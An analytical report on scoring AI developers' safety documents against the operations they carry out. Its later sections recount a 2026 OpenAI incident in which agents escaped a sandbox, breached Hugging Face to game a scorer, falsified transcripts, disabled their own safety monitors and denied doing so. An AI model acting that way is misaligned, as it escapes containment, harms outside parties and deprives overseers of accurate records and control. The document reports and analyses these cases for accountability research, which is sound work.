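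Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could produce one convincing argument and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk that engineers gather throughout development, and that safety work on military equipment continues until the equipment leaves service. That describes good practice, but the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case missed the risk that destroyed the aircraft.

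Feakins and colleagues also want safety cases to include evidence about the organisation. They say that arguments about a company's culture may matter more as models become more powerful, whereas they read Hilton and colleagues as implying that such arguments matter only for less capable systems. In the worked example, the second sub-claim assumes that an on-call engineer will stop the agent even if that delays a senior colleague's project. The company could support this assumption with records of how often staff had stopped an agent, how long they had waited first, and what happened to them when the alert was false.

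## Scoring a document against the list of operations

A reviewer who has listed a company's operations and their attributes can count how many of them a document describes. Several research teams have scored AI documentation, but they mostly counted the topics it covered. A system card can cover every topic in a scoring scheme without describing a single test or training run.

### What earlier studies counted

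*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) began with 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For each card, it marked 11 subjects as "detailed", "mentioned only" or "absent". More than 90 per cent of the cards covered the model's architecture. About 65 per cent covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

They then automated the method and applied it to 50 models, including some from the largest companies. Software searched the web for each item in their framework, and three language models voted on how to score the results. The whole process cost less than $3. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60. The largest gap was in deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

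These marks are close to the ones a reviewer of operations needs, but a passage marked "detailed" can still be general. A card could get the top mark for jailbreak testing by explaining the method and the scores, without giving the version tested or the safeguards running. The marks are also uncertain, because Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human coders, and three language models can all make the same mistake. Their paper also describes a framework of 23 items but lists 36.

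*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew up 43 ethical requirements, mostly from published guidelines, and marked each as present or absent in ten model cards. Five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 of the requirements between them, and five cards for models then popular on Hugging Face covered 11. With only two marks, a coder has to score one vague sentence the same as a page of evidence.

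Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues studied OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*. Two annotators listed the card's claims and settled the list with a third expert in about ten hours of meetings. They found 74 claims and inferred 22 requirements from them. Twenty-nine of the claims concerned biological and chemical capabilities, while only one, a benchmark result, supported the requirement that GPT-5 be fair.

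This study comes closer to testing whether a card supports its conclusions. But Khuu and colleagues define a claim as a statement about a capability or a threat that the developer has mitigated. A sentence recording that 40 agents ran for 20 hours would not obviously count as one. They also do not report how often the two annotators agreed before the meetings.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies rather than documents. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked whether 13 companies disclosed each of 100 pieces of information about their main model. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each.

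The average was 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because they added 55 indicators and made others stricter, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 in 2024. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

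Six of the 100 indicators concern an identified operation, the model's final training run. They cover its computing power, duration, hardware, energy use, carbon emissions and water use. None covers which tools the model had or how much of its activity anyone monitored. Other indicators refer to "internal products and services", but these seem to concern the developer's own products and their monthly users, not staff use of unreleased models.

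*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 fields of information for each of 30 agents. Some fields resemble attributes on the reviewer's list, including approval requirements, monitoring, emergency stops and sandboxing. Eight fields concern safety, and the team found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The share without public information was highest for agents that businesses use to automate their work, at 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat products.

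The Agent Index describes how a product works, not what its developer did with it. An entry on sandboxing, for example, might explain the product's normal settings without covering any particular test. Staufer and colleagues also excluded products used only inside a company, so the study didn't cover staff use of unreleased agents.

| Study | What it measured | Closest it came to a particular operation |
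|---|---|---|
| Mamirov and colleagues | How fully documents covered each topic | Red-teaming results, worth 1 per cent of the score |
| Puhlfürß and colleagues | Whether a card addressed each requirement | Details of audits, found in one card of ten |
| Khuu and colleagues | Claims about capabilities and mitigated threats, and their evidence | Tests by outside experts |
| Wan and colleagues | Whether a company disclosed each piece of information | Resources used in the final training run |
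| Staufer and colleagues | Public information about product features and safety | Published test results for some agents |

None of the five studies measured whether documents described the high-risk operations a company had carried out. A high score in any of them is therefore weak evidence that a company described its internal deployment or its tests with safeguards off. A low score is more informative, since a company that publishes nothing about safety testing can't have described its tests.

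### How to mark a document

The reviewer's list has eight kinds of operation and seven attributes, chosen before anyone opens the document. If it contains one operation of each kind, there are 56 combinations to mark, or *cells*. One cell might be the network reach of a particular cyber test, and another the monitoring coverage of a training run. For each cell, a coder asks these questions in order:

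1. Does the document identify this operation and state a fact about this attribute that records could contradict? If so, the cell is *specific*.
2. If not, does it give a policy, limit or usual practice for this attribute that applies to this kind of operation? If so, the cell is *general*.
3. If neither is true, the cell is *absent*.

Each cell gets the highest mark that any passage earns for it. One passage can fill several cells. For example, the invented notice for test CT-118 would earn a specific mark for all seven attributes.

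A statement can be in the past tense or include a number and still be general. For example, "We have delayed releases when tests raised concerns" is general because a reader can't tell which releases were delayed.

A count of mentions is easy to raise with one broad sentence. If "we monitor all our AI systems" counts for every kind of operation, it fills eight cells, a seventh of the total. The coders should accept this if the sentence does apply to all eight. If the wording is only "we monitor our systems", they have to decide which operations it covers and apply the same rule throughout.

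Coders mark the operating limit "Cyber tests use at most 50 agents" as general because it doesn't identify a specific test, even though records could show a breach. They can flag limits like this and report how many of the cells marked general contain one.

A statement that something did not happen can also be specific. Staufer and colleagues use "None" when they confirmed that a feature was absent and "None found" when they found no public information. Similarly, "no monitor was running during test CT-118" is scored as specific. If the document doesn't mention monitoring at all, the cell is marked absent.

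Coders should score redacted passages on the text that remains. If a document replaces "40 agents" with "fewer than 50 agents", a record could still contradict the statement, so the cell still counts as specific. If the document removes the number entirely, the cell no longer counts as specific, but the coders should note the redaction so that readers can distinguish it from information the document never included.

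Two people should score the document separately before they compare results. It helps if they have different backgrounds, as in the GPT-5 study, where one annotator knew AI safety practice and the other knew machine learning. They should also agree in advance whether to follow the document's references to other published documents, so that both score the same material.

Software can help find passages. Wan and colleagues gave an AI agent the same search task as their own team for six companies. On average, the agent missed information that the team had found for eight indicators per company, but found additional information for 13. Some of what it retrieved only looked relevant, and experts had to identify those cases, so people should still assign the marks.

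The developer should see the draft scores too. After companies responded to the Transparency Index, their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. A reviewer should correct a mark if the developer points to a published passage that the coders overlooked, or publishes the missing detail. A private assurance shouldn't change the score, because the score is for the document.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

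OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. The 20-page document names no individual model, test or training run, so coders cannot score any of the 56 cells as "specific" and must decide only whether each is "general" or "absent".

The table marks six short passages. "Egress" in the second means traffic leaving the sandbox.

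| Passage | Operation and attribute | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" | Training runs: approval and evidence | General | "May" allows a run with no assessment |
| "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | Staff use: network reach | General | It identifies no sandbox, and "by default" allows exceptions |
| "provisioning of access may be monitored and logged" | Staff use: monitoring | General | It is about who receives access, and even that monitoring is optional |
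| "we have treated models as crossing a capability threshold" | Public release: approval and evidence | General | It describes past decisions but names no model |
| "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" | Public release: stop conditions | General | The rule applies when risk is unacceptable, which OpenAI judges |
| Expert input "may include independent third-party evaluators" | Tests run by contractors | Absent | It mentions outside evaluators but gives none of the seven attributes of their work |

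Two careful coders could disagree about the sandbox passage. It appears in a list of security measures, beside the heading "Insider threats". One coder might read it as covering every place where OpenAI runs a model, including training environments and cyber tests. The other might apply it only to access by staff and contractors. The first reading would fill several more cells than the second.

The passage on scope matters most for internal deployment. The framework's processes apply to covered models that OpenAI has made available to outsiders and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, where they address the risk of a model evading oversight. The document doesn't specify which cases, so the statement would be true whether OpenAI applied the processes to one internal model or to nearly all of them.

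The sentence also limits the kind of risk. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risks of internal use, *including* the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Read literally, OpenAI's sentence extends the processes only to that risk. A reader can't tell whether the framework would apply if an internal agent damaged another company's systems while doing exactly what an employee had asked.

This sentence shows that internal use is partly within the framework's scope, but it doesn't fill any cell by itself. It also weakens other passages as evidence, because if a general statement about safeguards applies to internal use only "in some cases", the coders have to decide whether it counts for staff use at all. The simplest rule is to mark the statement as general and note its limited scope. A reader would learn more from a high number of such notes than from the marks alone.

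OpenAI could make the sentence much clearer without naming a model. For example, it could say that the processes apply to every internal model that can run code on company systems. The cells would still be general, but a reviewer could tell whether a particular agent was covered.

The framework doesn't mention giving selected customers access with reduced safeguards, so all seven attributes of that operation are missing. It also has almost nothing on scale. The closest it comes is describing access to the parameters of unreleased models as "rate limited", without giving a figure.

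By contrast, four pages define tiers of capability. The highest cyber tier, for instance, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This definition is precise, and it is useful because it shows what OpenAI considers dangerous. But it earns no marks here because it describes what a model can do rather than what OpenAI did with one.

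The framework is a standing document for all covered models, and OpenAI states that it publishes the details of its assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches. It would therefore be unfair to criticise the framework simply for having no specific cells. A reviewer judging the company's disclosure should also mark the system cards and other reports, then combine the results. The absent cells are a better reason for criticism, because a standing document could easily include a general rule for each. The scope sentence is another, because system cards published at launch may not cover a model that only staff use.

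### Passages from system cards

System cards can be much more specific. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four companies. Samadi examines whether an outside reader can follow the reasoning from test results to the decision to release, rather than counting disclosures. Several passages Samadi discusses would be marked as specific.

In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic explains that it had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but could not rule it out. It therefore released the model with protections under ASL-3, a standard defined in its policy. The card identifies the model, the safeguards and the reason for using them, so the cells for safeguards and for approval and evidence are both specific for the public release of Opus 4.

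Google DeepMind's shorter model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model did not reach any of the company's Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model could make severe harm much more likely. Test records could contradict this, so the evidence cell for the release is marked specific. But the definitions of these levels and the basis for the conclusion are in a separate report. A coder who marked only the card could not tell what the result meant, which is a good reason to mark related documents together.

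Samadi notes that for its o1 system card, OpenAI tested a near-final version of the 2024 model and warned that the released version might perform differently. OpenAI also described its results as a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting or longer runs might reveal more capability. A coder can mark the model version as specific for the tests, but should not copy that mark to the public release, which used another version.

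In a part about a laboratory troubleshooting benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 card refers to a "campaign with 12 independent PhD experts". The phrase is specific about only one attribute, scale, and records could contradict the number it gives. Khuu and colleagues point out that the card doesn't identify the experts or explain why it leaves out their names. Names are not among the seven attributes, but without them or a date an auditor would have more trouble finding the right records.

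Meta's report on Muse Spark, released in April 2026, assesses the model's risk separately before and after safeguards. Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological capability was probably in Meta's high-risk category without safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable with them. Readers can therefore tell which results came from the model without safeguards. Many safety scores are hard to interpret without that information.

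These passages concern releases and the tests that preceded them. Khuu and colleagues found a similar emphasis in their GPT-5 study. They classified most of the card's 22 requirements as applying after deployment and only two, both about training data, as applying before it. The specific cells for a system card are therefore likely to cluster in a few rows of the reviewer's list.

The examples can't show how common specific statements are, because Samadi and Khuu's team chose them to make other points. Most of the cards also date from 2024 and 2025. To estimate that rate, coders would have to mark every cell for a complete set of current documents.

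### An invented tally

Suppose that two coders mark all the public documents of an invented company against a list with one operation of each kind. After resolving their disagreements, they report these results:

| Operation | Specific | General | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run in which the model uses tools | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Dangerous-capability test with safeguards off | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Staff use of an unreleased agent | 1 | 3 | 3 |
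| Agents doing AI research on the developer's own systems | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Test run by a contractor | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Selected customers' access with reduced safeguards | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Public release of an agent that acts on live sites and accounts | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Later change to a released model | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total (56 cells)** | **14** | **24** | **18** |

The documents mention 38 of the 56 cells, so their coverage is 68 per cent if any mention counts. If only specific mentions count, they cover 14 cells, or 25 per cent. Both figures are correct, so the company could publish the first and a critic the second.

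Suppose the reviewer had decided in advance that the three riskiest operations were the training run, staff use of the unreleased agent, and the agents doing AI research. Those three operations have two specific cells out of 21, or just under 10 per cent. The other five have 12 out of 35, or 34 per cent. The company therefore discloses much less about the riskiest operations than the overall figure of 25 per cent suggests.

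The reviewer has to choose the riskiest operations before marking the document. A reviewer who chose afterwards could instead pick the capability test, the public release and the contractor's test, which together have nine specific cells out of 21, or 43 per cent. Readers should be able to see why and on what date the reviewer chose the operations.

Giving general statements partial credit would let the company raise its score without describing anything it had done. If each earned half a mark, the company would score 46 per cent, and it could reach 63 per cent by writing one general sentence for each of the 18 absent cells. Reporting the specific and general totals separately avoids this problem, because the extra sentences would leave the specific figure at 25 per cent. Mamirov and colleagues recognise that developers may try to maximise their scores, and argue that requiring substantive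 detail makes this harder.

If six of the general cells contain measurable operating limits, the reviewer should report that too. The company's statements in 20 cells, or 36 per cent, could then be checked against records. The company would deserve some credit for those limits, although a reader still wouldn't know what happened in any particular operation.

A reviewer should publish the whole table, because the total doesn't show how the specific cells are distributed. In this example, the 14 specific cells are spread across seven operations, and none has more than four. The same total could come from two operations described completely and six with no specific details. An auditor would find it much easier to check those two operations, but would learn nothing about the other six.

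The coders also have to report how far they agreed. Suppose their original marks were as follows:

| | Second coder: specific | Second coder: general | Second coder: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: specific** | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| **First coder: general** | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| **First coder: absent** | 0 | 1 | 16 |

They agreed on 48 cells, or 86 per cent. Some of that agreement could be luck, since two people who assigned the same numbers of each mark at random would agree on about 35 per cent of cells. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

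(0.86 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, the Transparency Index's 89.4 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.75, if both scorers awarded points at the average rate from before companies responded. Its scorers chose between only two marks, so they would have agreed more often by chance.

Neither figure shows where the disagreements were. At least one coder marked 17 cells as specific, but the coders agreed on only 12 of these. Depending on how they resolved the other five, the share of cells scored as specific could have been anywhere from 21 per cent, with all five decided against the company, to 30 per cent, with all five decided in its favour. A reviewer should publish that range beside the 25 per cent. If another company scored 28 per cent, the difference would be too small to support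 a claim that its documents were better.

### What a score cannot show

The coders mark what a document states, so a false statement can earn as many marks as a true one. If a company writes that its monitor read every command in a test, the coders mark the cell as specific even if the monitor was off. OpenAI's framework refers to "27/7/365 incident response capabilities", presumably a harmless slip for 24/7/365, and correcting it would not change any mark.

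A high score doesn't mean that the safeguards were good. A company could disclose that it ran a model with full internet access, no monitor, no stop conditions and no approval. If it also gave the version, safeguards and scale, all seven cells would be specific. Another company that ran a far safer test but described it in one vague sentence would score much lower.

The score could give companies a bad incentive if customers or journalists treated it as a safety rating. A developer with poor practices would have to choose between a low score for saying little and a high score for admitting them, and the admission might damage its reputation more than the low score. The reviewer should therefore publish the content of the most important specific cells along with the totals, so readers can judge the practices.

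The score also can't show whether a company broke a rule, because the missing detail may be optional or may appear in a confidential filing. A reviewer who has only public documents should describe the result as public coverage.

Finally, the score depends on how complete the list is. Suppose the invented company had also carried out two operations that the reviewer didn't know about and no document mentioned. Adding them to the list would add 14 absent cells. The share of cells scored as specific would fall from 25 to 20 per cent, and the share mentioned would fall from 68 to 54 per cent. The two coders' rate of agreement would not have revealed the omission, because both worked from the same list.

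Comparisons between companies are unreliable for the same reason. Each operation that an open company reveals adds seven cells that its documents may leave empty. Reviewers can reduce this bias by comparing companies only on kinds of operation where the sources are similar, and by publishing the length of each list with the score.

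## Comparing documents with what the systems did

A document can score well and still give no warning of what later goes wrong. A reviewer can test for this by taking a known incident, reading what the developer had already published about that kind of operation, and working out when the developer learned of the problem and whom it told. The best-documented incident of 2026 is the July breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI published a long technical report on it and let outside investigators read the agents' transcripts.

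### What OpenAI had published before the breach

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, public since May, describes sandboxes and the coverage of internal models only in general terms. Sandboxes have "restricted egress by default", and processes cover internal models "in some cases". The framework also has a section on how OpenAI detects, investigates and reports critical safety incidents. SB 53 defines most of these by death, injury or catastrophic damage, so the section might not have applied to a break-in that hurt nobody.

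The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no law required a system card, transparency report or other public document about it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, was also involved, but the agents in the tests ran without the safeguards that customers get.

### How the breach developed

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the first signs to 20 April, when agents wrote a file of their own to an internal service that supplied them with software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission. At about that time, an internal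 OpenAI team noticed examples of both the messaging and the internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The run continued until the agents' traffic took the service down on 4 July. Responders discovered only then that the agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

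Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and soon had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one part of a server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. It announced the breach on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

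Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, an alert about that activity led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, it found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

Even then, OpenAI had trouble accounting for every copy of the model. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July they found and shut down another, little-used version. A developer that cannot immediately list its running models will also struggle to write a complete filing about them.

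### What the investigators added

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. For the investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

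Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of starting the message board, they could produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) places more emphasis on agents looking up solutions, but it also describes agents that continued for days after finding the right answer.

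The two investigations also differ over the agents' attempts to falsify their records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be right if they concern different copies of the records. Anyone checking a document against transcripts would need to know which copies an agent could alter.

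METR could not check OpenAI's account of the early warnings in May because OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This limit also excluded the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions.

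### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI took nine days from 11 July to find out, and then told people quickly. But agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and staff had noticed unauthorised access at about that time, almost eight weeks before the company understood how serious the problem was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the technical report as an account of several missed warnings.

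OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen such activity in May. Someone writing a safety document on 6 July could therefore have asked the responsible leaders and received an honest answer that omitted the message board, the most important fact.

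OpenAI's public description of the main model also changed. In its first statement, OpenAI described it as a more capable "pre-release" system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), so readers might have expected a system card to follow. In August, OpenAI called it an internal research prototype, not intended for release and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

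OpenAI's August post gives the dates when OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public, but no date for telling a government. If the EU code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach applied, it would have run from about 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. The warnings in the weeks before that would not have started the five-day period unless OpenAI had recognised one of them as a serious incident.

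### Would a more specific document have helped?

Suppose OpenAI had prepared a notice on 7 July, before the tests resumed. The table uses only facts that someone at OpenAI could have known that day and that OpenAI and METR later published.

| Attribute | What the notice could have stated | What a reader might have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate, plus GPT-5.6 Sol | Has either model tried to leave its sandbox before? |
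| Tools and network reach | No direct internet access; software packages through a shared internal service | What can the shared service reach? |
| Safeguards | Customer safeguards off, including the filters for dangerous cyber activity | What replaces them? |
| Scale | Tens of thousands of agents, some with far more reasoning time than customers get | Can anyone supervise that many? |
| Monitoring | Security alerts, but no monitor reading the agents' reasoning | Why not, when other internal work has one? |
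| Approval and evidence | Staff had tested the sandbox and rebuilt the shared service | Did they repeat the tests after the rebuild? |
| Known failures | Agents had taken over the same service in June; some had reached the internet in May | Why resume now? |

The monitoring entry would have been especially useful. Before July, OpenAI had automated monitors reading models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. The general statement "we monitor our internal agents" would therefore have been true of much of the company's work but not of the operation that went wrong.

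OpenAI estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The July system might have done worse, because OpenAI later used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors for reviewing old transcripts, and some of those improvements may have reached the August system. Still, the notice would have exposed a gap that OpenAI could have closed.

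The notice would not have revealed the software flaws that the agents used. OpenAI describes several as previously unknown, so no one could have listed those. The notice might even have reassured a reader by accurately reporting that staff had tested the sandbox.

The "known failures" entry is harder to judge. The leaders would probably have omitted the message board if they had written the entry from memory, but they might have learned about it by asking each team that worked with the models. Having to write the notice could therefore have done more good than anything a regulator did after reading it.

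By contrast, "restricted egress by default" remained a fair description throughout. The controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found another way out. The framework's sentence was of little use as a warning because no record of the breach would have proved it false.

Documents about the commercial product would not have helped much either. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with the instructions and supporting software that customers get could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. These preliminary experiments suggest that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor guide to the model's behaviour in these tests.

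The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of future incidents to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards. A notice would have recorded most of this in advance, leaving investigators more time to find out what caused the behaviour, which is harder.

### Incidents in tests and on outside websites

Anthropic's three breaches, which it disclosed in July, are a clearer example of a developer not knowing about a danger. Anthropic believed the tests were offline, so a more specific document would only have repeated the mistake. Checking the connection before each test and recording the result in the notice could have exposed the danger.

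The fourth incident happened in January but was discovered only in August. During those seven months, even a complete and honest summary of what Anthropic knew would have left it out. More detailed documents cannot fix that unless they also lead the company to search its records.

Further cases involved models from Meta and Google during tests run by Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models' security. A contractor running a test may hold the logs and know the network settings better than the developer does. If the developer's document mentioned only "third-party testing", it would be too general to show who was responsible for containment. To be more specific, the developer would have to ask the contractor which systems the test could reach, and the contractor would have to check. If the contractor's staff wrongly believed the sandbox was closed, both companies could report in good faith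 that it was.

In the case involving Australia's Medicare portal, the incident took place on 18 June and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. That interval alone does not show how long the developer kept the information to itself, because the developer may have found the activity only during a later search. A filing needs to give both the date of the event and the date of its discovery so that readers can tell weak monitoring from slow reporting.

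OpenAI did know about another incident and chose not to publish it. In the spring, its agents wrote to a German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

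According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI's reason was that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Both points could be true, but the earlier reports described only a type of behaviour, so neither their readers nor the site's owner could have known from them that OpenAI's agents had filled this particular site. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the case does not fit cleanly into either the security-breach or the serious-harm category of the EU code.

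Disclosing a danger does not always prevent it. In July, users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and entire databases without consent. According to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. If that summary is right, users may have missed the warning or underestimated it, or the product may have given them too little protection.

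### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

After the July breach, OpenAI made its monitoring commitments more specific. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its August post required monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and testing with tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, it extended the requirement to all other work in which they can use tools.

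The wording became looser again in the safety overview for Astra, where OpenAI wrote that it was "deploying misalignment monitoring broadly". OpenAI also reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

On 3 October an agent using another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, suppressed security alerts during an internal coding task. On 6 October an Astra agent removed its own safety monitor and later wrongly denied doing so. OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October and did not rate them among its most severe, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents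 starting software with monitoring switched off.

"Broadly" is compatible with all of these cases, but the August requirement is not, because it allowed no tool-using Astra agent to run without a monitor. Although the requirement named no individual operation, a reviewer with OpenAI's records could have found a breach of it. The October cases would probably also have contradicted OpenAI's November claim to monitor all internal deployments that use tools, if OpenAI had already made it.

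A more specific safety overview could have given the share of internal agents that had a working monitor. It could not have explained the behaviour, because OpenAI still did not have "a satisfying explanation" when it disclosed the cases. OpenAI was then testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. The simulation result gave some warning, because halving the flags still left some, but readers could not judge how much warning it gave without the number of flags.

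### OpenAI's framework for disclosing incidents

OpenAI had begun to change its approach to disclosure before October. After the wiki case, the company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, Gizmodo reported. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour.

Any employee can flag a possible case of misalignment, which OpenAI defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Safety and alignment staff then investigate what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

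- Cases that need little further investigation should be public within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation should be public within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, including those that may require notifying third parties, have no fixed deadline.

OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face breach on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets no deadline for the kind of incident that outsiders most need to hear about. Taking time over a complex investigation is reasonable, since an early account may be wrong. But in July OpenAI published a short statement within a day of connecting its agents to the breach, and a full report five weeks later. The framework could require the same two stages, with a deadline for the first.

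The October disclosure was faster than several earlier ones. Counting from the events, OpenAI published twelve business days after the first and ten after the second, which would just meet the target for a minor investigation.

| Event | Date of event | First disclosure of the developer's role or the activity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest case in OpenAI's six reports | October 2025 | 16 September 2026, with the new framework | About 11 months |
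| German wiki | Spring 2026 | 4 September, by outside researchers | Months |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| Hugging Face breach | From 11 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face; 21 July, to the public | 9 and 10 days |
| Agents weakening their monitoring | 3 and 6 October | 20 October, to the public | 17 and 14 days |

The delay for OpenAI's earliest case is measured up to the September publication date. Some reports describe the six cases as covering the previous six months, but the Reuters report in the Business Times dates the earliest to October 2025.

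OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, they also do not include every known case or represent the full range or severity of cases that the framework covers. OpenAI decides which cases qualify, so a reader cannot use the reports to estimate how many it left out. But one of the six reports concerns an unreleased model in training, which passed on unauthorised instructions to ignore OpenAI and hide cheating. A system card for a finished product might not have included this case.

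### Whether the documents changed afterwards

If an incident undermines something in a system card, the developer should add a dated note to the card, because someone who opens it a year later may never find the incident report.

The GPT-6 Astra system card has a log that could hold such notes. In entries dated 22 September, OpenAI recorded corrections to results from a misconfigured health test, a new appendix on two other models, and revisions to a section on how models reason about their own grading and monitoring. These changes improve the account of the tests, and the last one concerns a kind of behaviour that contributed to the July breach. But OpenAI reported no incident in these entries, and published what it learned from the breach in separate reports and posts.

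OpenAI also amended its account of the breach itself. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company disclosed its agents' limited use of four accounts on outside services, and stated that incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute were separate. He argues that such changes are not a failure if they are dated, because readers can then see what the company knew at each point.

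OpenAI also said that Astra, its next flagship model, was not involved. According to the company's technical report, another model in Astra's family took part in the 19 July intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Both statements can be true because the later stages of that model's training differed from Astra's. But a reader who saw only the first statement would not learn that a closely related model was involved, so the statement would be more useful if it also gave that model's version.

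### Hindsight and missing cases

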